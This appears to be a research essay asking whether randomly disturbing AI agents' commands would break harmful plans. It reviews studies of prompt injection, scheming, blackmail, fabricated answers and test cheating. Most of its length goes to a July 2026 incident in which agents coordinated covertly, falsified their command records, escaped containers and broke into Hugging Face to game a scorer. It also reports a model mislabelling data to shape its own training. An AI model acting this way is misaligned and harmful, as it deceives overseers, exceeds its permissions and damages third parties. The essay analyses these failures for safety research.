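An average can hide a fault that makes an agent much less safe. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had led Qwen3.6 to obey a planted instruction and ran the damaged model on the full AgentDojo benchmark. The attackers' success rate rose from 31% to 43%, while the share of useful tasks the model completed rose slightly, from 56% to 58%. In tasks set in Slack, the workplace chat program, the attackers' success rate rose from 57% to 92%.

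The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result shows that such faults exist, but not how common they are. Still, an operator who checked only whether the work got done would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Action noise is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, as flipped bits in the model's weights can, because it doesn't change the model. A flipped bit stays flipped, so the same altered model chooses every command in the run, and any weakness it causes lasts from one command to the next. Action noise draws a new disturbance for each command, and the unaltered model chooses what to do next.

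Plan length matters less with weight faults than with fresh noise on each command. If one weight fault in ten wrecks the agent, 90% of runs survive whether the plan has five steps or 500. If fresh noise ruins one command in ten beyond repair, only 0.5% of 50-step plans survive. A large part of the case for action noise is that it disrupts long plans more than short ones, and weight faults don't do this. The bit-flip study can still test whether harmful behaviour needs a more intact model than useful behaviour does, but it found no good sign of that.

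An agent can also obey a planted instruction by sending a single message, so many of these runs may have contained no long harmful plan for noise to break.

### Rule-breaking at different temperatures

Sampling temperature changes the agent's choice before it acts. If an option has probability p at a temperature of 1, its weight at temperature T is p^(1/T), and dividing the weights by their sum gives the new probabilities. Suppose a model breaks a rule 10% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it breaks the rule only 1.2% of the time, and at zero it never does. Raising the temperature again brings the violations back.

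Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured the effect of sampling temperature with a well-known test in which a trading agent can profit from inside information. They ran the test 300 times on each of seven models at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never broke the rule at any temperature. Mistral Small 3.2 broke it in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often at higher temperatures. Two other models broke the rule far more often at some temperatures above zero than at zero, which counts against the hope that randomness will disrupt misconduct. Qwen3 235B broke it in 1.7% of runs at zero and in about 30% from 0.7 upwards. DeepSeek V3.1 went from 5.3% at zero to 53.3% at 0.6, then declined at higher temperatures.

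DeepSeek's rule-breaking peaked and then fell as the temperature rose. A single choice between two words would not produce this pattern, because the less likely word would become steadily more common, but never more common than the other. The decision probably depended on many earlier words, any of which could change the course of the model's reasoning.

Repeated batches of 300 runs at the same temperature differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a tenfold increase. The zeros are harder to interpret because, as Libert and colleagues point out, the three models with zeros may have sound dispositions or may have learned to recognise a published test. All seven models are more than a year old.

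Refusals of harmful requests also become less consistent at higher temperatures. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful requests, with five random draws at each of four temperatures. Llama 3.1 8B gave conflicting responses, such as refusing once and helping another time, to 5.1% of the requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. But the average rate of full compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1, where it was 3.0%. Larsen suspects that the models' answers at higher temperatures were less coherent and did not really engage with the request.

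A low average compliance rate offers little protection if someone can repeat a request. In Larsen's data, the model fully complied with one request for harmful instructions in 8 of 20 answers across the different settings. If every attempt had that 40% chance, five attempts would produce at least one compliant answer 92% of the time.

Much higher temperatures might stop harmful behaviour by making the agent incoherent, but they would stop useful work too. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, found that a coding agent using a common sampling rule fixed 46% of software issues at a temperature of 1 and none at 1.5. With a stricter rule that allows only words close in likelihood to the most likely one, the agent fixed 52% at both temperatures. The stricter rule keeps the agent working by excluding most of the randomness,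 so it would presumably keep a harmful plan working too.

These experiments show that randomness does not inherently favour good behaviour. If an agent's most likely choice is to obey the rule, random variation can only make it break the rule more often.

### Invented answers after tool faults

Disturbances can also lead an agent that had no harmful plan to mislead its user. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks using real files, databases and a local web server. The first time an agent made a particular call, the researchers' software introduced one of nine kinds of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases went away half the time on a retry. The other faults were permanent, so the agent had to find another route, which every task provided, or report that the data was unavailable.

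Over 2,100 runs, the agents reached the right answer 45.6% of the time. In 37.1% of runs, they failed honestly, by reporting the problem or giving no result. In the remaining 17.3%, they presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The outcome depended more on the kind of fault than on the model.

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
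| Garbled data | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

These rates are for runs with a planned fault. They do not measure the increase that the faults caused, because agents also make mistakes without faults. But the rate for missing data includes runs in which the fault changed nothing, such as when the tool returned a single row that the software could not shorten, so the rate among runs that lost data is probably higher.

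"Invented" covers two different failures. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales file, added them up correctly and reported revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. It got no error message and may have believed its answer. In other runs, the system denied the agent permission to read a file. The agent then had a clear sign that something was missing, so a confident answer in those runs looks more like dishonesty.

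A short instruction to report missing data and never make up a value reduced invented answers after permission denials from 15% to 6%, but the rate after missing data barely changed, from 38% to 40%. An agent can follow such an instruction only if it notices that data is missing.

Agents seldom checked partial or garbled data from a tool, repeating the call at most once in 554 of the 609 runs where this happened. When a persistent fault produced a visible error, agents that retried the call three or more times invented an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. Kaynar and colleagues had expected the opposite, that agents might invent answers after many failed retries.

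Writing out their reasoning helped the agents resist bad data. When the researchers stopped them from doing so, correct answers stayed at about 45%, but invented answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The ability to recover did not by itself prevent invented answers. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered in 67.6% and 62.9% of runs, but DeepSeek invented an answer in 5.5% of runs and Claude in 19.0%.

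Adding a stronger model to monitor the agents, and code to check their figures against the tools' replies, reduced invented answers to 10.8% and raised correct ones to 56.3%. These additions helped much less when data was missing, reducing invented answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor started only after an error appeared, and a shortened file produces no error. A sum of half the rows also passes the code check, because it matches the rows the agent received.

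This strengthens the case against hiding the disturbance. If a command runs on the wrong data but appears to succeed, an honest agent can report something false. The operator might then struggle to tell whether the report was false because of the noise or because the agent was trying to deceive, unless somebody checked it against the log of altered commands.

### When an obstacle invites a workaround

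Clear errors can also lead agents to bypass access controls. In their main experiment, Kaynar and colleagues prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted that restriction on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4 began giving itself access to the locked files, and its success rate after permission denials rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, the less capable agent, rose only from zero to 4.2%. The experiment permitted this repair, but the same step could be a serious breach in a company's file system.

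*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found that, in reported safety incidents, coding agents that failed at complex tasks mainly resorted to unauthorised changes and deception. In incidents that began with a request to fix a bug, the study counts 155 unauthorised changes, 76 cases of deception and 60 of fabrication. It covers only cases where something went wrong, so these counts cannot show how often agents that get stuck behave badly. Nobody had injected errors in these cases, but action noise would make agents get stuck more often, and some might then break a rule they would otherwise have followed.

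### Inclination and ability

Two quantities determine how often an agent does harm. Let i be the share of runs in which it tries, and a the share of those attempts that succeed. Harm then occurs in a share

i × a

of runs. The earlier formulas for noise over long plans all concern a. If noise also makes agents more inclined to misbehave, it has to reduce a by a larger factor just to compensate. An agent that tries twice as often has to fail more than half of its formerly successful attempts before the noise does any good.

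Researchers usually report a single rate, which can hide the difference between a safer agent and a less capable one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report of a joint exercise by government AI institutes, describes tests that Canada's institute ran in English and Farsi, including tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information. When the agents misbehaved, they often finished the harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi. The testers found that the agents were no safer in Farsi, just worse at using the tools. One model passed 57.1% of the safety tests in English and 47.4% in Farsi, and the other passed 24.4% and 20.5%.

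Failing tools accidentally interrupted harmful tasks, which is what action noise is meant to do. The effect was not selective, because translated tools often failed and left other tasks incomplete too. The testers expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve. Similarly, action noise would protect less against agents that are better at repairing errors.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) records what an agent writes, what it attempts and what it changes as three separate risks. An outside barrier can reduce the changes an agent makes without affecting what it attempts. An operator who added action noise and saw fewer successful violations would need the record of attempted commands to learn whether the agent had stopped trying.

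### Fragile schemes

Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the operator wants. Some of the best evidence that it is fragile comes from Hopman and colleagues, who reported in 2026 that removing a single tool cut an agent's rate of scheming from 59% to 3%, according to the paper's abstract, or to 7%, according to the researchers' own post. Either drop is large and might seem to support the idea that a small disturbance can ruin a harmful plan.

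Removing a tool differs from noise in two ways. It blocks the tool every time, so retrying is useless. It also changes the situation before the agent decides what to do, so a lower rate of harmful behaviour may mean that fewer agents tried it rather than that more failed.

To produce the fall from 59% to 3% purely by making attempts fail, noise would have to stop about 95% of them. If the scheme depended on one command that the agent could not retry, the noise would have to drop 95% of commands. If the scheme had ten steps and any dropped command ruined it, dropping about 26% would be enough. Even at that rate, the 200-step useful task from the earlier calculation would grow to more than 800 steps, with three extra steps per repair, and would succeed only about one time in ten. Removing a tool, by contrast, does not affect work that never uses it.

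Small changes to the prompt can have equally large effects, and they raise the rate of scheming as readily as they lower it. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 400 scenarios, because earlier studies, including Hopman and colleagues', had used only a few. With no long-term goal, pressure or hints in the prompt, the agents schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. A long-term goal, such as staying in use, raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in four of the agents. Threatening bad consequences for failure, without such a goal, added only 2 to 8 percentage points.

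The absolute rates are probably too high. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed. They also relied on a language-model monitor that, when checked against human labels, caught every case of scheming but had accuracy and precision of 83%. Those three figures can all hold only if the monitor labelled every run in the check as scheming, so the check does not show whether it can recognise an honest run. The large difference between prompts is better evidence than the absolute rates.

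In the same experiments, pressure alone often made agents reason about a scheme without carrying it out. When the prompt included detailed hints about how to proceed, this happened in only 0.3% of Qwen3-8B's runs but still in 19.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

Other studies have moved rates of misconduct a long way with a few words:

- *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports that three permissive lines in the prompt raised the rate of blackmail from 18% to 68% in Ministral 8B, and from 28% to 61% in Gemma 3 12B.
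- In the insider-trading test, Libert and colleagues changed details with no moral importance, such as names and phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B broke the rule in anything from 0% to 88.7% of runs.
- *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested a warning that gave the chance of an audit. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points across three models as the stated chance rose.

These changes affect what the agent decides to do, so they provide little evidence about whether a determined agent would finish its plan if some of its commands failed. The agent's sensitivity to wording could also work against the operator, because an error message adds text for the agent to read, and nobody can predict how that text will affect its behaviour.

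Warning the agent about the noise might deter it from a plan that now looks likely to fail, but this is speculation, and the evidence on warnings is mixed. When Ruan and colleagues told five agents that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning, three schemed about five percentage points more often.

### Harm in one step, and by several routes

Some harmful acts depend heavily on context but have no long sequence of actions to disrupt. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to label records in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When told that the opposite label would be used against the behaviour, it gave the wrong label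 in 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

Changing one sentence accounted for nearly all the difference in Opus 4.8's inclination. The act itself is giving a one-word label, and a one-step plan leaves almost nothing for action noise to disrupt. If noise switched one label in ten to the other label, it would correct a tenth of the wrong labels and spoil a tenth of the right ones.

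In an early version of the experiment, a low token limit also reduced the number of wrong labels without making Opus 4.8 any more willing to give the right ones. Lynch and colleagues first allowed the model up to 10,000 tokens per call and measured a mislabelling rate of 50.0%, but some calls ran out of tokens before the model reached its answer. With 32,000 tokens, the rate was 74.4%.

An agent may have several ways to carry out a longer harmful plan, so it can switch to another if a dropped command spoils the first. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked at a simulated AI laboratory and had objected to a planned training run. Its behaviour varied across 20 runs even without added noise, but it interfered in 19 of them, secretly in 11 and openly in eight. Its methods included setting to zero the vectors that marked the internal representations the training was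 meant to remove from a model, editing configuration files, rewriting code and fabricating the expected measurements.

The scenario came from a deliberate search for failures, and in 12 of the 20 runs the model wrote that it might be in a test. The runs show that one inclination can produce several different plans, but they don't measure how often Gemini would sabotage a real laboratory.

### An experiment with matched tasks

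Directly testing whether random disturbance breaks harmful plans more than useful ones requires matched harmful and harmless tasks. *SEAM* (2026) has such pairs for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In the harmful version, the agent can discover the harm only by combining information from the screens it sees. Apart from one weaker agent, the open-weight and flagship agents carried out the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of tasks when they did not reason first, and in 17.5% to 51.9% when they did. They completed 91.8% to 99.6% of the harmless versions.

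The researchers added no noise, but completion rates were high enough that a fall would be easy to see if somebody dropped commands in both versions. Recording attempts as well as completed actions would show whether the noise had stopped harmful commands from working or had changed how often the agents issued them. But these agents mostly fail to notice the harm, so they have no reason to hide it. An experiment on covert plans would also need a monitor that could catch an agent after a slip.

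## How precise real cheating and break-ins by AI agents are

In the matched screen tasks, most agents did harm without noticing it. Other agents have cheated or broken into computers while recognising that their developers had not intended this, and their transcripts show roughly how many steps they needed. Coding agents can often cheat with a few commands. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That took many more steps over several days, but hundreds of agents worked on it at once, and the attack continued despite many individual failures.

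### Copying a fix that already exists

Many coding tests ask an agent to fix a bug that people have already fixed. The designers give the agent an open-source project as it was before the fix, describe the bug, and run hidden tests on the agent's solution. If they accidentally leave the project's later history in the folder, the agent can list the changes, open the one that fixes the bug, and copy it. That takes three steps, or a few more if the fix is hard to find. An honest solution involves reading unfamiliar code, finding the cause, writing a fix, and checking that nothing else has broken.

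This cheat is about as short as the three-step one in the earlier calculation, but a slip rarely ruins it. If noise drops the command to open a file, the agent can send the command again because the file is still there. If noise drops one command in ten and the agent can repeat each dropped command once, all three steps succeed 97% of the time, compared with 73% if any slip ends the attempt.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested how far agents go to find an existing fix. Nine models each attempted 20 tasks three times, working on the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the programming toolkit LLVM. Gui had removed the later history, blocked the internet and given the agents read-only access to files, so there was no fix to find. Nearly all the models still looked for one. They typically started with the project's visible history, then tried parts of git's storage that programmers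 rarely open, and finally searched the rest of the disk.

In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made seven kinds of search before it gave up and planned a fix of its own. The searches were independent of one another rather than steps in a long plan. Any one of them could have found the fix, so a dropped command would have removed one of seven chances, and only until the agent tried again. In another run, GLM-5.3 Flash made three attempts. When its first download returned nothing, it tested the connection again to confirm that the command had failed, which is also how an agent would notice action noise.

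The searches were this long only because they kept failing. If the environment had contained the fix, an early search would probably have found it. Gui cites an analysis by Cursor, a code editor company, in which one leading model had retrieved an existing fix for most of the tasks it solved. The model's score fell substantially when Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web.

Models differed a lot in how often they searched for a fix. Gui's results for the FFmpeg and LLVM tasks cover 72 combinations of model and task, leaving out Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui reports separately, and a build problem for which looking through installed software is partly ordinary work. The models searched in 35 of the 72. Some of those 35 may be innocent, because Gui counts listing the system's folders of installed libraries as searching. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched in eight of its nine tasks and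 Kimi K2.7 Code in none. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui considers cheating on any of the 20 tasks.

### Cheating when honest work goes badly

According to Gui, agents usually began with an honest attempt and started searching when it stalled. No model searched on two of the 20 tasks, which were to correct a badly formatted email address and to add a missing label for a file type. Honest fixes for these take about a line each, so cheating would have saved nothing. More models tended to search on harder tasks. Agents probably also run more commands of every kind on hard tasks, so they have more chances to do something that counts as a search.

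Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave five models text versions of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. They also provided a folder of files in which they had hidden the solution and the game's faulty source code. A program recorded whenever the agent opened the solution or exploited the fault. For most models and games, cheating became more common with each increase in difficulty. Forbidding cheating reduced the rate in every model but did not eliminate it.

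In Wordle, cheating also tolerates noise better than honest play. Suppose a player has three guesses and noise replaces each with a random word 10% of the time. A cheater who knows the answer can enter it three times and fails only if noise replaces all three guesses, which happens in 0.1% of games. An honest player who needs three undisturbed guesses gets them in 73% of games.

Roth and colleagues then let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier ones. The models often played several games before they first cheated, and after that they almost always cheated again. They had won some of those earlier games and lost others, so the experiment does not show that repeated failure caused the cheating. They may just have taken several games to find the file. Either way, noise would have to prevent the first discovery, because an agent that has found the file can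 use it in every later game.

These results suggest that noise could lead more agents to cheat, because it makes honest work stall more often. If noise barely affects the success of a three-step cheat, total cheating would then go up. Neither study added noise, so this is an inference from how agents respond to difficulty.

### The July 2026 break-in

The most detailed accounts of the break-in are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that AI agents did most of the reading, and METR warns that those agents made mistakes.

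OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the collection of real software flaws described earlier. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through one shared service. On 8 July, an agent stuck on its task found it could leave messages on that service. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board over the next five days.

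Many of these agents were stuck because their task had no solution. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the flaw the agent is supposed to use. Noise could not have favoured an honest plan on those tasks, because there was none.

However, a short cheat was available. An agent proved that it had broken into a program by submitting a secret code, and the agents worked out how the test generated these codes. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that this took four hours. As far as METR could tell, an agent could then have earned a perfect score by computing and submitting its code. The agents didn't do this because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second check would search their transcripts for signs of cheating, though OpenAI was not running such a check.

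Because of this mistaken belief, the agents spent days on a cheat that could have taken a few steps. Some tried to swap the programs they had to attack for easier ones, some tried to falsify the record of their own commands, and others tried to find out how the scorer worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the attempts to understand the scorer, and about 700 agents joined it. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, according to the AI agents that classified them.

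An agent that expects a check may therefore choose a longer plan, which should make noise more effective, so deterrence and noise could in principle work together. But the longer plan also gave the agents a reason to cooperate.

The attack itself went through about six stages, each of which depended on the one before.

| Time (UTC) | Stage |
|---|---|
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed on the internet |
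| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal private files |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | A second agent runs its own commands on a server |
| 11 July, late evening | Agents gain full control of at least one machine |
| Around midnight | An agent gains broad access to a connected group of machines |
| 12 July, early morning | Agents reach further groups of machines |

By the end, according to OpenAI, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single server to broad control over several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

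### How a group absorbs errors

A plan shared by hundreds of agents can survive a mistake that ends one agent's run. On 9 July, one agent falsified the output of one of its own commands, and its transcript ended about 22 seconds later, probably because it had crashed its own system. Its technique did not spread, but another agent found a way to do the same thing and posted reusable code for it that afternoon. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had altered their records.

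The group also learned from failures which routes to avoid. One agent volunteered to test a way of forcing its computer to restart, and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes or so, other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. Organisers looked for volunteers among agents that had little of their computing budget left or believed they had already spoiled their own chances. These agents had almost nothing to lose if a test failed.

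Agents could use shared notes to continue the work of agents that had stopped. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer saw that the first agent had already inspected one piece of software, so it decided not to repeat the work. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator access to it.

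Hundreds of parallel attempts have the same effect as the retries in the earlier formula, without taking longer. In an invented example, a break-in has six stages, and all 700 agents try each stage until one succeeds, then move on to the next. An undisturbed attempt at a stage succeeds 1% of the time. Each attempt takes ten commands, and disturbing any one of them ruins the attempt. The last column shows the 200-step useful task with three extra steps per repair.

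| Commands disturbed | Success of one attempt | Break-in, one try per agent at each stage | Break-in, ten tries per agent at each stage | Useful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 6.7% | 0.5% | 83% | nearly 100% | 85% |
| 20.6% | 0.1% | 2% | 99% | 35% |

With one try per agent, moderate noise reduces success at the break-in and at the useful task by similar amounts, and heavy noise nearly always stops the break-in. With ten tries each, heavy noise hardly affects the break-in but still ruins most of the useful work. A single agent that tried each stage once would succeed once in a trillion attempts even without noise.

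The model assumes that attempts fail independently. That is doubtful for the agents' own mistakes, since nearly all the agents ran on the same AI model and may have shared its weaknesses. But an operator would normally draw the noise separately for each agent, so errors from action noise would usually be independent, and a group tolerates independent errors best.

### Scripts and checks

An agent can also carry out many operations with one command. Agents shared files on the message board by cutting them into pieces, and METR identified 5,855 files in more than a million entries, or about 180 pieces per file. Many agents used scripts that sent all the pieces at once, so noise that acts on an agent's commands would disturb only the command that starts the script. If noise instead dropped one piece in a hundred and nobody sent it again, only 16% of such files would arrive complete.

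About 1,150 of the files that METR sorted by type, roughly one in five, were corrupted or incomplete. The agents' attack went ahead despite this high rate of failed transfers.

The agents also developed ways to catch one another's mistakes. In one case, several agents were maintaining a replacement program that only one of them was allowed to update. The program disappeared and its owner did not answer. A second agent tested its own copy, announced a countdown to give others time to object, and then uploaded it. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically. In many cases the agents followed rules like these sensibly, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step and went ahead when nobody replied.

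### What exposed and stopped the agents

Under the safety proposal, a slip in a covert plan should get the agent caught. OpenAI's systems detected suspicious behaviour early, but detection was not enough. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported scanning of the research network. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were misusing the shared service, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

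The agents then accidentally exposed their activity by using the shared service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The investigation found that somebody had gained administrator access, and OpenAI took the service offline and replaced it, which erased the agents' messages. According to OpenAI, its security incident leaders did not yet recognise how significant the communication between agents was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages.

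Noise might have caused such an outage sooner, because agents that repeat failed commands create more traffic. But only the amount of activity would have exposed them, and an honest group of agents under the same noise could also overload a service.

Many attempts failed during the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack continued because the agents had other routes. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from connecting to the internet, and the agent found a way around them. Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots, and others looked for connections that it would accept. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol tried to extend its access from one server to a wider set of machines, but Hugging Face's system blocked it.

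At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reports that the company detected the intrusion largely with its own AI. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after an alert about later activity on its own systems.

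Neither account suggests that one badly executed command exposed the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks but rarely about avoiding human attention. Few considered telling a human what was happening, and none tried to.

### Where noise might have helped

Noise would probably have done the most damage to the agents' experiments on their own systems. To falsify a command's output, an agent had to interfere with the process that ran its commands, and a mistake could leave it unable to run any further commands. If noise had dropped a command halfway through such an attempt, more agents would have disabled themselves. The group would still have had the posted instructions, but fewer agents could have used them.

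In another fragile project, agents tried to learn about the scorer. An agent would set up a small program to report to the message board when the scorer ran, then submit its answer, which ended the agent's run. From then on the plan was open-loop, because the agent could no longer repair the program. Volunteers tried this repeatedly on 10 July, apparently without success. Early the next day, one agent, helped by about a dozen others, got its program to report the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Noise could have spoiled more of these attempts, but only during the preparation, when the agent could still test and fix its program.

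Noise might have helped against the attack on Hugging Face mainly by delaying it. The agents needed about 30 hours to get from the first credentials to running commands on a server, and the coordinators stopped about nine and a half hours later. If every stage had taken a third longer, the coordinators would have stopped before the agents could run commands there. With one command in ten disturbed, the earlier estimates of repair effort imply a delay of 5% to 42%. But the agents spent much of those 30 hours finding a method that worked, which does not necessarily take longer when commands need repeating. Also, nobody had planned the coordinators' exit as a safeguard.

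Noise would also have affected less of what the agents did once they controlled outside computers. They installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that regularly fetched and carried out instructions. OpenAI could have disturbed the commands the agents sent from their test environment, but not the operations this program then performed on Hugging Face's servers.

Agents might have disabled the noise program. By 11 July, they could break out of their container, the enclosed part of the computer assigned to them, and replace part of the system that carried out their commands. They could have tampered with a noise program running in that part. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR analysed, contain commands whose results agents had falsified. They did this only in small tests, but an operator could no longer have been sure which commands had run.

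A plan can do serious harm even if it fails. The agents were trying to fool ExploitGym's scorer, and METR found no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July. But they had broken into Hugging Face as a step towards that goal. Noise that made them less likely to reach that goal would have protected Hugging Face only if it had stopped them before the break-in.

Random changes to commands could also have made the damage worse. One agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials. If an agent had used such a key only to inspect a machine, a random change to the command might have deleted the machine.
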